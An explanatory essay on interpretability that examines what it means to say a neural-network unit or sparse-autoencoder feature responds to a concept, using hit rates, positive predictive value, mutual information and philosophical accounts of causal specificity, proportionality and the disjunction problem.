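# Activation on concept inputs: what it shows about a unit in a neural network and what it misses

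## What is claimed when a unit is said to respond to a concept

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned by looking inside it. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Researchers often pick one activation, look for the inputs on which it rises, and give it a short description such as "Arabic script" or "errors in code". People then use the description, for example to explain why a model gave a certain answer or to watch for deception while the model runs. How far they can rely on the description depends on what it means, and the usual phrase, that some part of the network "responds to" a concept, can mean at least four different things.

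### Units, features and labels

A unit is any part of a network whose activation is a single number. The most familiar unit is the neuron, one entry in a layer's list of activations. A direction in activation space is also a unit, and its activation is a weighted sum over the neurons in a layer. In a language model, each unit has a new activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). A unit is active at a token if its activation is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher has chosen.

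The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that one can identify across contexts, like "a dog" or "the colour red". Some of the concepts in a network may have no human name, so a unit's inputs may share a concept even when they look like a jumble.

Units often activate for several unrelated concepts, and such units are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions an earlier example from the vision network Inception v1, a neuron that activates on cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps encode several, though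 Barez and colleagues point out that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

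where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on this input, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rewriting and also penalises total activation, so that nearly all the fᵢ are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues drew 4,096 features out of a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. A feature is a unit like any other, with one wrinkle: it belongs to the SAE, and the SAE only approximates the model.

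Reading through the activations of 34 million features by hand is impractical, so another language model often writes the label, the short description of a concept that researchers attach to a unit, after reading some texts on which the unit is active. A model then uses the label to predict the unit's activations on new texts, and more accurate predictions give the label a higher score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that counts only the improvement over an uninformed guess, and adds that even such an improvement is not sufficient proof that the unit has a single meaning.

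### Four claims

Someone who attaches the label "Golden Gate Bridge" to a unit might mean any of these:

1. The concept drives the unit. Putting the concept into an input is sufficient, with everything else as it was, to activate the unit.
2. The unit is mainly about the concept. Most of what activates the unit is the concept.
3. The unit is only about the concept. Nothing else activates it.
4. The model uses the unit as a sign of the concept. The model's output depends on the unit's activation, in a way that fits the concept.

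Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fits this label but supports only some of the claims. It activated strongly on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, which is evidence that the concept drives it. Its strongest activations in ordinary text were essentially all on references to the bridge, so it seems to be mainly about the bridge, at least when strongly active. Weaker activations also occurred on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments, so it is not only about the bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, which partly supports the claim about use.

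A unit that is only about a concept is also mainly about it, but otherwise you can infer little about one claim from another. Korean text can activate a neuron that is mainly about other things. Conversely, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a feature that activates only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps on a larger scale. They had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored 0.9 or better, 82 activated on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Those 82 are only about 6% of the features, but their label scores did not reveal the problem.

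*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020), a study of neurons in Inception v1 that activate on curved lines, draws similar distinctions. It separates causality (the neuron responds to curves, not to something that tends to accompany them), generality (it responds to many sorts of curve) and purity (it has no meaningful second function). In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron corresponds to "blue" if it is strongly active whenever the word appears, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone manipulates it. This combines the claims "drives", "only" and "uses".

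*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a unit has a single meaning just when it maps onto one causally relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation. It holds that other common criteria either give inconclusive evidence that a unit meets this standard or make the unit easier for people to understand. If that is right, the claim about use matters most, and the claims about inputs are evidence for it. But which claims matter depends on what one wants the unit for. Someone who only needs a detector for mentions of a bridge needs the claims about inputs to hold, but not the claim about use.

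### An experiment on inputs

A concept-input test presents inputs that contain a concept and checks whether the unit activates. The researcher chooses the inputs, so the test is an experiment and can support causal claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which has associations at the bottom, effects of interventions above them, and counterfactuals about single cases at the top. They place labels on the bottom rung because a label that predicts when a unit activates is supported only by an association. That seems right for texts that a researcher has merely collected. But a researcher who adds the concept to an input and changes nothing else can say that the addition made the unit activate. Because the intervention is on the input, it supports no conclusion about what the unit's activation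 then causes.

Testing whether a unit responds to a concept requires changing the concept while keeping the rest of the input the same. Many of the images that most strongly activated one curve neuron were pictures of clocks, and Cammarata and colleagues warn that an observer could have mistaken it for a clock detector. More pictures of clocks would not have exposed the mistake, but curves without clocks can, and Cammarata and colleagues drew many of those. Joshi and colleagues likewise point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other does not.

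Templeton and colleagues came close to the ideal with a feature for addition in computer code. It activates on the name of a function, `bar`, when the function's definition returns x + y, but not when it returns x * y. Since the definitions differ by only one character, the feature could be tracking either addition or just the plus sign. A second pair of programs helps distinguish these possibilities. Both programs define one function that adds and one that multiplies, but `bar` calls the first in one program and the second in the other. The feature activates only when `bar` calls the function that adds. Most concepts are harder to isolate. For example, it is much harder to remove the deception from a paragraph while keeping everything else the same.

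### One row of a table

Suppose a researcher gives a network 1,000 inputs that contain a concept and 1,000 that do not, then counts how many of each activate a unit.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 960 | 1,040 | 2,000 |

The hit rate, which many papers call sensitivity, is the share of concept inputs that activate the unit, P(active | concept present), which is 950 out of 1,000 here, or 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of other inputs that activate the unit, P(active | concept absent), which is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of activations that occur when the concept is present, P(concept present | active), which is 950 out of 960, or about 99%. This PPV applies when half the inputs contain the concept, and it is lower when the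 concept is rarer.

A concept-input test fills only the top row. If the bottom row held 950 and 50 instead of 10 and 990, the hit rate would still be 95% and the unit would still pass the test, but the PPV would fall to 50% and the unit would be active on nearly every input. Reading the 95% as the PPV confuses a conditional probability with its inverse. This is an old mistake in statistics, and it is easy to make when looking only at inputs that contain the concept.

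The matched comparison inputs in a careful experiment belong in the bottom row, but they cannot represent the whole row, because the researcher chose them to be as similar as possible to the concept inputs. A polysemantic unit may also respond to inputs that are very different. For example, a researcher studying a unit that seemed to respond to Korean would probably not think to test it on HTTP requests.

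The table is better evidence for some of the four claims than for others. The hit rate bears on whether the concept drives the unit, provided the comparison inputs are good. Whether the unit responds "mainly" to the concept depends on the PPV. "Only" requires a false-alarm rate of zero over every input the unit might ever meet, so no sample can establish it, though one clear counterexample can refute it. The table can't be used to test the claim about use, because it contains no outputs. Bricken and colleagues note that an SAE learns from activations alone, so in theory one of their own features could reflect a pattern in the training data that has no relevance to what the network does. Templeton and colleagues tested a code-error feature on misspelt variables in three programming languages, on a misspelling in ordinary English (where it stayed inactive) and on division by zero. They concluded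 only that it "activates in response" to bugs, and used other experiments to test whether it affected the model's behaviour.

### "Mainly" by count and by strength

The PPV counts every activation equally, however weak. For some units, such as the Arabic script feature studied by Bricken and colleagues, this makes little difference. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Arabic script also accounts for most of the feature's total activation, so the feature responds mainly to Arabic script whether activations are counted equally or weighted by strength.

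The curve neuron is a less clear case. It activates on about 11% of cases, usually weakly. Its strong activations, which reliably go with curves, are so rare that they do not show up on a plot of how often each level occurs. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each level by its strength. One author sorted over 800 images by hand, and on the weighted measure curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. That is a thin majority for a neuron that serves as a model case, even if labelling errors explain part of the remainder, as the researchers suspect. Many of the images outside those two groups turned out on closer inspection to contain subtle curves.

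*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) uses a more extreme weighting by strength. It divides a neuron's activation on its strongest trigger by the sum of its activations over all triggers, with each trigger presented alone and at the same intensity. A neuron that reaches 8 on one trigger and 1 on each of two others scores 0.8, and a neuron with a single trigger scores 1. The measure does not depend on how often each trigger occurs in practice.

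Activations are weighted by strength because larger ones should move the output more. Bricken and colleagues have a strong case for this in their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the next-token scores is close to linear, but they concede that for larger models the argument rests on conjecture and heuristics. For some purposes, counting activations regardless of strength is better. For example, if an alarm goes off whenever a unit's activation rises above zero, a weak activation on the wrong input causes a false alarm just as a strong one does.

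### Three meanings of "specificity"

Papers on these questions often use the word "specificity", but not always with the same meaning. In Anthropic's work it means PPV. Bricken and colleagues describe it as the context usually being present when the feature is on, and Templeton and colleagues follow them. In statistics it means the proportion of actual negatives that a test gets right, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains. This equals one minus the false-alarm rate. Both quantities are about 99% in the table above, but they can differ widely. If a unit activates on only 10 of the 1,000 concept inputs and on 10 of the others, its specificity in the statistical sense is still 99%, while its PPV is 50%.

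Philosophers use "specificity" in another sense. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) treats causal specificity as one of three important characteristics of causal relationships. It concerns how finely changes in a cause map onto changes in an effect, and how close the relation comes to one cause, one effect. A volume knob has more causal specificity than an on/off switch. Causal specificity is a matter of degree and structure, and no single cell or ratio in the table measures it. It is safest to avoid "specificity" on its own and to use "PPV" for Anthropic's quantity, "false-alarm rate" for the statisticians', and "causal specificity" for the philosophers'.

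## Causal specificity and proportionality in the philosophy of causation

Most events have many causes, so C can be a cause of E and still be a poor answer to the question of what E depends on. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with examples from biology and psychology. The same problem arises when a unit is labeled with a concept that activates it, because the unit may not be mainly about that concept. The philosophers' definitions help to describe what such a label misses, and some are precise enough to calculate with.

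### Causes as things one could change

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation is called interventionism, and it builds on the idea of an experiment. It goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the situation with variables, each of which can take at least two values. A target is red or not red, and a pigeon pecks or doesn't.
2. Imagine an intervention on one variable, X. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, gives three conditions for this. The intervention must cut X loose from whatever normally sets it, it must affect the other variable, Y, only by way of X, and it must be independent of Y's other causes.
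3. X is a cause of Y if, in some background circumstances, some such intervention on X would change Y.

In a careful concept-input test, X is whether the concept is in the input and Y is whether the unit is active. The change to the input must affect Y only through X, and this is the condition most likely to fail. Woodward illustrates such a failure with an example that goes back to John Locke. Pounding an almond into paste changes its colour, but it also changes so much else about the almond that it is a bad way to find out what the colour does. It is similarly hard to remove the deception from a paragraph without changing other things about the text.

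The definition is easy to satisfy. Franklin-Hall (2016) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that X counts as a cause of Y even if only one sort of intervention on X changes Y, and only in one set of circumstances. By this standard, the activation of the polysemantic neuron that responds to Korean and three other kinds of text has at least four causes, and someone who had tested only Korean could truthfully report that Korean text causes the neuron to activate.

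Woodward intends the definition as a minimum. Two causal claims can both be true and still differ in ways that matter to a scientist. Besides causal specificity, Woodward discusses stability (whether the relationship survives changes in background conditions) and proportionality. Stability matters to anyone who wants a label to hold on new kinds of input, but causal specificity and proportionality bear more directly on what the label should be.

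### Dials and switches

Fine-grained influence is one of Woodward's two senses of causal specificity. In his radio example, the tuning dial has more of this influence than the on/off switch, because the dial can select among many stations while the switch only turns the sound on or off.

Woodward connects this to David Lewis's notion of influence, which Lewis (2000) introduced in *Causation As Influence* to try to analyse causation itself. On Lewis's definition, quoted in Goh (2020), C influences E if a substantial range of slightly different versions of C would each have brought about a corresponding version of E, and those versions of E are not all the same. For instance, if someone throws a stone at a vase, a slightly later or harder throw would make the vase shatter a little later or into more pieces. In Woodward's ideal case, different states of the cause lead to different states of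 the effect, and some state of the cause leads to each state of the effect.

The standard scientific example of a cause that is much like a dial is DNA. Changing a DNA sequence changes an organism's development in a way that depends on exactly which part changed. The cellular machinery that reads the DNA is also a cause, but it is not much like a dial, because interfering with it changes development in a general and wide-ranging way.

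A concept that is either present or absent can only be a switch for a unit, but one that comes in degrees, such as how angry a text is, could be a dial. For example, one unit's activation might rise steadily from 0 to 10 as texts get angrier, while another's jumps to 10 for even slightly angry texts. Both units could have a hit rate of 100% on angry texts, but anger has much finer influence over the first unit.

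In Woodward's other sense, a causal relation is more specific the closer it comes to one cause having one effect. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, illustrate this with an antibody and a type of antigen that interact only with each other. Smoking fits the ideal poorly because it has many effects. For a unit, the ideal would require that the concept activate no other unit and that nothing else activate this one. The claim that a unit is only about a concept requires only the second condition.

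A unit can be specific in one sense but not the other. Its activation might track anger closely but also rise on Korean text. Or it might activate only on Korean text, but at the same level regardless of what the text is about or how much Korean it contains.

### Causal specificity in bits

In 2015 Griffiths and colleagues proposed a way to measure causal specificity with information theory. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If an effect E takes each value e with probability P(e), its entropy is

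H(E) = −Σ P(e) log₂ P(e)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The measure of causal specificity is the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the effect:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The hat on C means an experimenter sets the cause instead of just observing it. H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains, on average, once you know what the experimenter set the cause to. The hat matters because two things with a common cause can share a lot of information even though neither affects the other. For example, a barometer reading helps you predict the weather, but not if you moved the needle by hand.

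Now take two concepts, X and Y, which occur independently of each other, each in half of all inputs. One unit activates when X is present and at no other time. Its mutual information with X is easy to work out:

- It is active on half the inputs, so its entropy is 1 bit.
- Once you know whether X is present, you know whether the unit is active, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.
- The mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

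Another unit activates when X or Y or both are present:

- It is inactive only when both concepts are absent, which happens on a quarter of inputs. Its entropy is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits.
- If X is present, the unit is certainly active, and the remaining uncertainty is 0. If X is absent, everything depends on Y, which is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 0.5 bits.
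- The mutual information is 0.811 − 0.5 ≈ 0.31 bits.

Both units have a hit rate of 1 for X. So does a unit that is active on every input, but its mutual information with X is 0 because there is no uncertainty about its activity to remove. The mutual information between a yes-or-no concept and a unit with a perfect hit rate can therefore be anywhere from zero to the maximum possible for such a concept.

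The units differ only on inputs without X. The X-or-Y unit has a false-alarm rate of 50% on those inputs, which lowers its PPV to 67%, while the X unit has a false-alarm rate of 0 and a PPV of 100%. When the concept is either present or absent and the unit is either active or inactive, mutual information adds nothing to the full table of hits and false alarms. But it summarizes the table in one number, and it also works for concepts and activations that come in degrees.

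How much information the X-or-Y unit shares with X depends on how often Y occurs. If Y is in only 1% of inputs, the unit shares about 0.96 bits with X. If a researcher keeps Y out of every input while adding and removing X, it shares a full bit, and the researcher can't tell it from the X unit. If Y is always present, it shares nothing. Similarly, the radio's dial controls the station only while the switch is on. Holding everything else fixed is the way to show that X drives a unit, but it hides how much of the unit's activity is due to X. Gebharter and Eronen take their probabilities from how often each value actually occurs, which is one option among several. Anyone who reports a figure in bits for a unit should say which inputs it comes from.

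### The pigeon that pecks at red

Proportionality concerns how to describe a cause. The usual example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who introduced the idea in 1992. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did it peck because the target was scarlet, or because it was red?

Both answers pass Woodward's minimal test, because changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped the pecking. But "red" seems better, since a crimson target would also have caused pecking. Yablo thought a cause should include all the detail relevant to its effect and no more. Woodward restated this as requiring that changes in the cause "line up" with changes in the effect. In the fuller version that McDonald quotes, the description of the cause should give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and only such information, so that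 it doesn't distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect.

We can adapt the example to a neural network by replacing the pigeon with a unit that is active only on red images, and the two descriptions of the cause with labels. A researcher might have 1,000 images, of which 500 are in warm colours. Of those 500, 200 are red, and 50 of the red ones are scarlet.

| Label | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV | Information shared with the unit |
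|---|---|---|---|---|
| "scarlet" | 100% | 16% | 25% | 0.12 bits |
| "red" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.72 bits |
| "warm colours" | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0.24 bits |

As labels for the unit, "scarlet" is too narrow and "warm colours" is too broad. A concept-input test catches only the second error, because many orange and yellow images don't activate the unit. "Scarlet" gets a perfect score, even though three quarters of the images that activate the unit aren't scarlet.

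The test can also fail to show that a label is too broad if the inputs don't cover the whole concept. Suppose the unit responds only to red. Someone who suspects that it responds to warm colours, and tests it only on tomatoes and fire engines, will get a hit rate of 100%.

### Too fine, or nearly empty

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality can't provide the standard its defenders want, which would rank "red" above "scarlet" and, more generally, let a biologist or psychologist give a better explanation than a physicist could. According to Franklin-Hall, Woodward's original criterion doesn't rank "red" above "scarlet", and the obvious repair ranks something much worse above both.

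The original wording doesn't settle what to compare scarlet with. If the alternative is "not scarlet", the description is misleading, because some targets that aren't scarlet are red. But if the alternative is cyan, the cause has only two values, scarlet and cyan, and the pigeon pecks at one and not the other. The changes then line up perfectly, as they do for red and not red. The same can be done for any effect by describing what actually happened in as much detail as one likes, then choosing one equally detailed situation in which the effect wouldn't have occurred.

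A badly designed experiment can create the same problem. If a researcher tests the unit above on 50 scarlet images and 50 cyan ones, it is active on every scarlet image and no cyan image. The hit rate is 100%, the false-alarm rate is 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit, so "scarlet" appears to be a perfect label. The researcher did include comparison inputs, but they were too few and too similar to one another.

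The obvious repair is to require that the values of the cause cover every way in which the effect might come about, or fail to. This requirement, which Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity, rules out scarlet and cyan because they leave out crimson and green. But it also makes the criterion select enormous lists of causes, since almost any effect could come about in many ways. If the pigeon would also peck when someone gave it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum, then "red, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" covers more possibilities than "red", so the repaired criterion selects the longer list. Similarly, an ecologist might explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in the number of foxes, but the criterion would select "a boom in foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens".

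Franklin-Hall argues that trading stability off against exhaustivity does not rule out long, uninformative lists of causes. A long list is usually less stable than a short one because it depends on more background conditions. The pigeon needs light to see red, for example, and may need moving air to smell food. But these conditions can be written into the list, as in "red in good light, or food in moving air". The resulting cause is perfectly exhaustive and perfectly stable, yet it contains almost no information about what made this pigeon peck, much like the explanation Molière mocked, that opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to make people sleepy.

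For a unit, the equivalent is the label "whatever makes it fire". This label has a hit rate and a PPV of 100% on any set of inputs, and no label shares more information with whether the unit is active. Nobody would write this label, but it is easy to get closer to it by adding "or" and a few more words each time an unexpected input activates the unit, and each addition will improve the scores. A high score therefore doesn't show that a unit has a single meaning, unless something limits what the label can include.

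Franklin-Hall considers two sorts of limit. A metaphysical limit would allow only variables that correspond to natural properties. A pragmatic limit might, for example, favour variables that people can currently manipulate, as the philosopher John Campbell suggests. Franklin-Hall is wary of the metaphysical limit because in practice one would probably have to read the natural properties off the science one was trying to assess. A pragmatic limit seems quite acceptable for labels, since people write labels in order to use them, but a limit that favours familiar concepts will count against units for concepts that have no human name.

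### Variables, values and the range of possibilities

Woodward accepts half of this. He agrees that his original wording allows the scarlet-and-cyan description, and he has replaced it. Under the new version, the better description of the cause is the one that captures more of what the effect depends on without implying any dependence that doesn't exist. "Red rather than not red" is therefore better than "scarlet rather than cyan", which omits what happens with crimson and green.

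The new version also no longer requires a one-to-one match, in response to a counterexample from the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. We can still say that Y is 6 because X is 3, even though Y would also be 6 if X were 22.

Woodward objects to the enormous list by appealing to the difference between a variable and its values. A target can't be red all over and green all over at once, so red and green are two values of one variable. But someone can tickle the pigeon or leave it alone whatever colour the target is, so tickling is a separate variable. The two causes also work by separate routes. If you blindfold the pigeon, red targets no longer make it peck, but tickling still does. A description with two separate causes includes this information, so it represents more of what the pecking depends on than the single variable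 "red or tickled" does.

Woodward's approach helps distinguish whether the X-or-Y unit is a polysemantic unit with two causes or a unit for one broad concept that covers both. The answer depends partly on how X and Y reach the unit. If they arrive through separate parts of the network, so that disabling one route leaves the other working, the unit has two causes and its label should list both. If they arrive through an earlier unit that is active for something X and Y have in common, one broader label is better. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem is the related question of whether a state that both X and Y can trigger represents X-or-Y, or represents X and sometimes misrepresents Y as X.) Woodward doesn't offer a general rule for when to merge variables, and in a real network the routes may overlap. Still, his approach makes it possible to investigate by experiment whether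 a unit is polysemantic or general, instead of judging by how neat the label sounds.

McDonald defends Woodward's original wording by restricting which variables one may use. A variable must be exhaustive (it always takes at least one of its values) and exclusive (it never takes more than one). Both requirements are relative to a range of possibilities that people usually leave unstated. If a paint chip could be any colour, a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan isn't exhaustive, so it can't be used. But if the chip comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, the variable is exhaustive, and it is correct to say that the pigeon pecked because the chip was scarlet. McDonald handles everyday claims in the same way. People can correctly say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, even though eating the leaves would have killed him too, because they take the alternative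 to be that he didn't drink it.

If McDonald is right, a label is correct or incorrect only relative to a range of inputs. "Scarlet" would be a good label for a unit in a system that only receives images from the paint factory, but not if the system also received other images. McDonald's way of avoiding the enormous list works less well for units, though. Exhaustivity in McDonald's sense covers one type of property at a time, such as the colour of the chip, so it leaves out tickling. A researcher looking at a new unit doesn't know which type of property to consider. The unit might respond to a text's language, topic, format or punctuation, and choosing one of these in advance assumes part of the answer.

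Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, answers Franklin-Hall by appealing to the purpose of explanations, which according to interventionists is to identify changes that would have made the outcome different. If the pigeon pecked at a scarlet target, you can learn from "because it was red" that the colour would have to change to something other than red. If the explanation is instead "because it was red, or someone tickled it, or someone fed it", you can't tell which of these to change. A moderately abstract explanation is best because it picks out the right factor and covers everything that matters about that factor.

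Blanchard limits this to explanations of single events. An explanation of why pigeons peck in general can properly list all the ways of getting them to do it. The distinction matters here because a label is a general claim about a unit. "Citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text" is an ungainly label, but it is more accurate than any one of its parts. It becomes a bad explanation only when someone uses it to explain a particular activation, such as why one message set off an alarm. That explanation has to identify which item on the list was in the message.

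### Proportionality as a number

Gebharter and Eronen measure specificity and proportionality by dividing the mutual information between cause and effect by different entropies. Dividing by the entropy of the effect, H(E), gives what they call the specificity of the cause, which is the fraction of the uncertainty about the effect that knowing the cause removes. Dividing by the joint entropy of cause and effect, H(E, C), gives their measure of proportionality. It reaches 1 only when each state of the cause goes with exactly one state of the effect and vice versa, so irrelevant detail in the cause lowers it.

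For the X-or-Y unit, three ways of describing the cause give these results:

| Description of the cause | Mutual information | Informativeness | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether X is present | 0.31 bits | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Which of X and Y are present (four cases) | 0.81 bits | 1 | 0.41 |
| Whether "X or Y" is true | 0.81 bits | 1 | 1 |

"X" scores poorly on both measures. The description with four cases is fully informative, but it distinguishes between X alone, Y alone and both together, and these distinctions don't affect whether the unit is active. Merging these three cases gives a perfect score. But Woodward advises against merging separate causes, and "whatever makes it fire" would get the same perfect score. So the measures can show that a label is too narrow, too broad or too detailed, but Franklin-Hall's objection to lumping applies to them in full.

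Gebharter and Eronen asked instead whether a higher-level cause, such as a mental state, can do anything that the underlying neural states don't already do. They found that a higher-level cause can be more or less proportional to an effect than the states underlying it, and that only evidence about the particular case can settle which. But it can never be more informative than those states, because all of its influence goes through them. In one of their constructed examples, the higher-level cause is slightly more proportional (0.085 against 0.069), but the lower-level cause is more informative (0.195 against 0.158). They conclude that proportionality has almost no bearing on whether higher-level causes have powers of their own. They also argue that Woodward's new version of proportionality, which no longer penalises irrelevant detail, is actually a demand for informativeness.

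Gebharter and Eronen's conclusion about informativeness also holds for labels. No label can be more informative about a unit than a complete list of the inputs that activate it, and "red" can at best be as informative as a list of shades. But a complete list would be useless to anyone who wanted to understand the unit. Gebharter and Eronen deliberately set aside practical advantages such as being easier to understand, which are the main reason for having labels. So proportionality may be irrelevant to their question and still be worth measuring here, because it gives someone choosing a label a reason to leave out details that make no difference.

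They also doubt that real systems often behave as neatly as the pigeon. The label "red" loses no information compared with a list of shades only if every shade of red has exactly the same effect. If one neural version of a mental state produces some further state with probability 0.7, and another version with probability 0.69, the higher-level description loses a little information. A concept such as "errors in code" covers many kinds of mistake, and it would be surprising if all of them activated a unit equally. A short label will therefore nearly always be an approximation, and it makes more sense to ask how much information it loses than whether it is exactly right.

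### Which disputes matter for labels

A researcher who labels units can ignore much of this debate, including whether psychology has causes that physics lacks and whether a disproportionate cause is really a cause, as Woodward thinks, or merely causally relevant, as McDonald thinks. Whatever the answers, "scarlet" is a poor label for a unit that is active on every shade of red. The disputes about what to compare a cause with and when to merge several causes into one are harder to avoid, because anyone who scores a label has to choose comparison inputs and decide how many alternatives the label may contain.

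Which effect one is trying to explain also matters. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock imagines a hook that can hold 20 pounds and a picture that weighs 32, so the picture falls. "It weighed more than 20 pounds" is the proportional explanation, but one could equally well give the exact weight and add a rule that pictures over 20 pounds fall and lighter ones don't. Hitchcock prefers the second explanation because weight also affects the picture's shipping cost and whether one can lift it, while "more than 20 pounds" is useful only for this hook. In his reply, Woodward agrees that the right level of detail depends on which effects one includes.

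The right label for the Golden Gate Bridge feature also depends on the effect being explained. "Golden Gate Bridge" is about right if the effect is strong activation, but too narrow if the effect is any activation above zero. A description in Hitchcock's style, such as "highest on the Golden Gate Bridge, lower on similar bridges and other monuments", would cover both. If the effect is the model's output, the feature's activation becomes the cause, and we have to ask again how much detail matters. A difference between weak and strong activation that hardly matters to someone reading the label might change what the model writes, or it might have no effect.

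## Why causes alone do not fix what an internal state represents

Suppose a unit in an image model activates on horses, and also on cows photographed on dark nights. One researcher labels it "horse" and counts the cows as mistakes. Another labels it "horse or cow on a dark night" and counts no mistakes. If 900 of its 1,000 activations are on horses and 100 are on cows at night, the first label has a PPV of 90% and the second 100%. The longer label also does better on proportionality. But the researchers agree about which pictures activate the unit and disagree only about what it represents, so more pictures won't settle the question.

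Philosophers of mind face the same problem with brain states. They distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal thing that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. In these terms, a unit is a vehicle and a label is a guess at its content.

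### The disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory of content is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that this makes error impossible. If cows on dark nights cause the same state as horses, then on this theory the state means "horse or cow on a dark night", so it is correct when a cow causes it. The same applies to any other cause. This is called the disjunction problem, and it matters because representations are supposed to be able to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of measles. Someone can say falsely that Colleen has measles, but if her spots mean measles in the way that smoke means fire, then she has measles.

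A brain state for dogs might also occur because of a fox at an odd angle, a dose of LSD, an electrode, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" A causal account has to explain why the state represents dogs and not these other causes. It also has to explain why the state represents the dog rather than an intermediate step, since a dog causes the state by way of reflected light and a pattern on the retina. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call the task of solving both problems at once "the hard problem". It is awkward for an image model because the model receives only pixels, even when the image shows a horse.

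Better statistics about which inputs activate a unit do not settle what the unit represents. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, and we want to explain this by saying that their visual system has misrepresented where things are. But their visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, likewise argue that a correlation between a neural network's activations and its inputs does not pick out one content over another.

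Fodor argued that counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as daylight, does not settle what the state represents. If only horses cause the state in daylight, it might mean "horse in daylight" instead of "horse". And even if it means "horse" by day, something has to explain why it doesn't mean "horse or cow" by night.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the thought that cows set off the state only because they look like horses, while horses would set it off even if cows never did. On this theory a state means "horse" if:

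1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, and horses do not depend on it in the same way.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from horses would immediately break the others.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog, whose salivation at a bell doesn't mean food, even though the dog salivates only because food came with the bell in the past.

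A researcher could test for this pattern with two separate edits to the network. One would stop horses from activating the unit, and the researcher would check whether dark cows still do. The other would stop dark cows from activating it, and the researcher would check whether horses still do. Zeroing the unit would not work because it breaks both links. If the cow link depends on the horse link but not the other way around, the theory counts the unit's responses to cows as errors. The neuron that responds to Korean text and HTTP requests would probably give a different result. If each of its links survives the loss of the other, the theory provides no reason to call either response a mistake.

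Electrodes are a problem for the theory because they can produce a brain state whether or not dogs do. Steering raises the same problem for a network, since a researcher can set any unit to any value whether or not horses activate it. Strictly, then, no unit meets the second condition. One could restrict the condition to causes that arrive through the input, but that would be an ad hoc fix.

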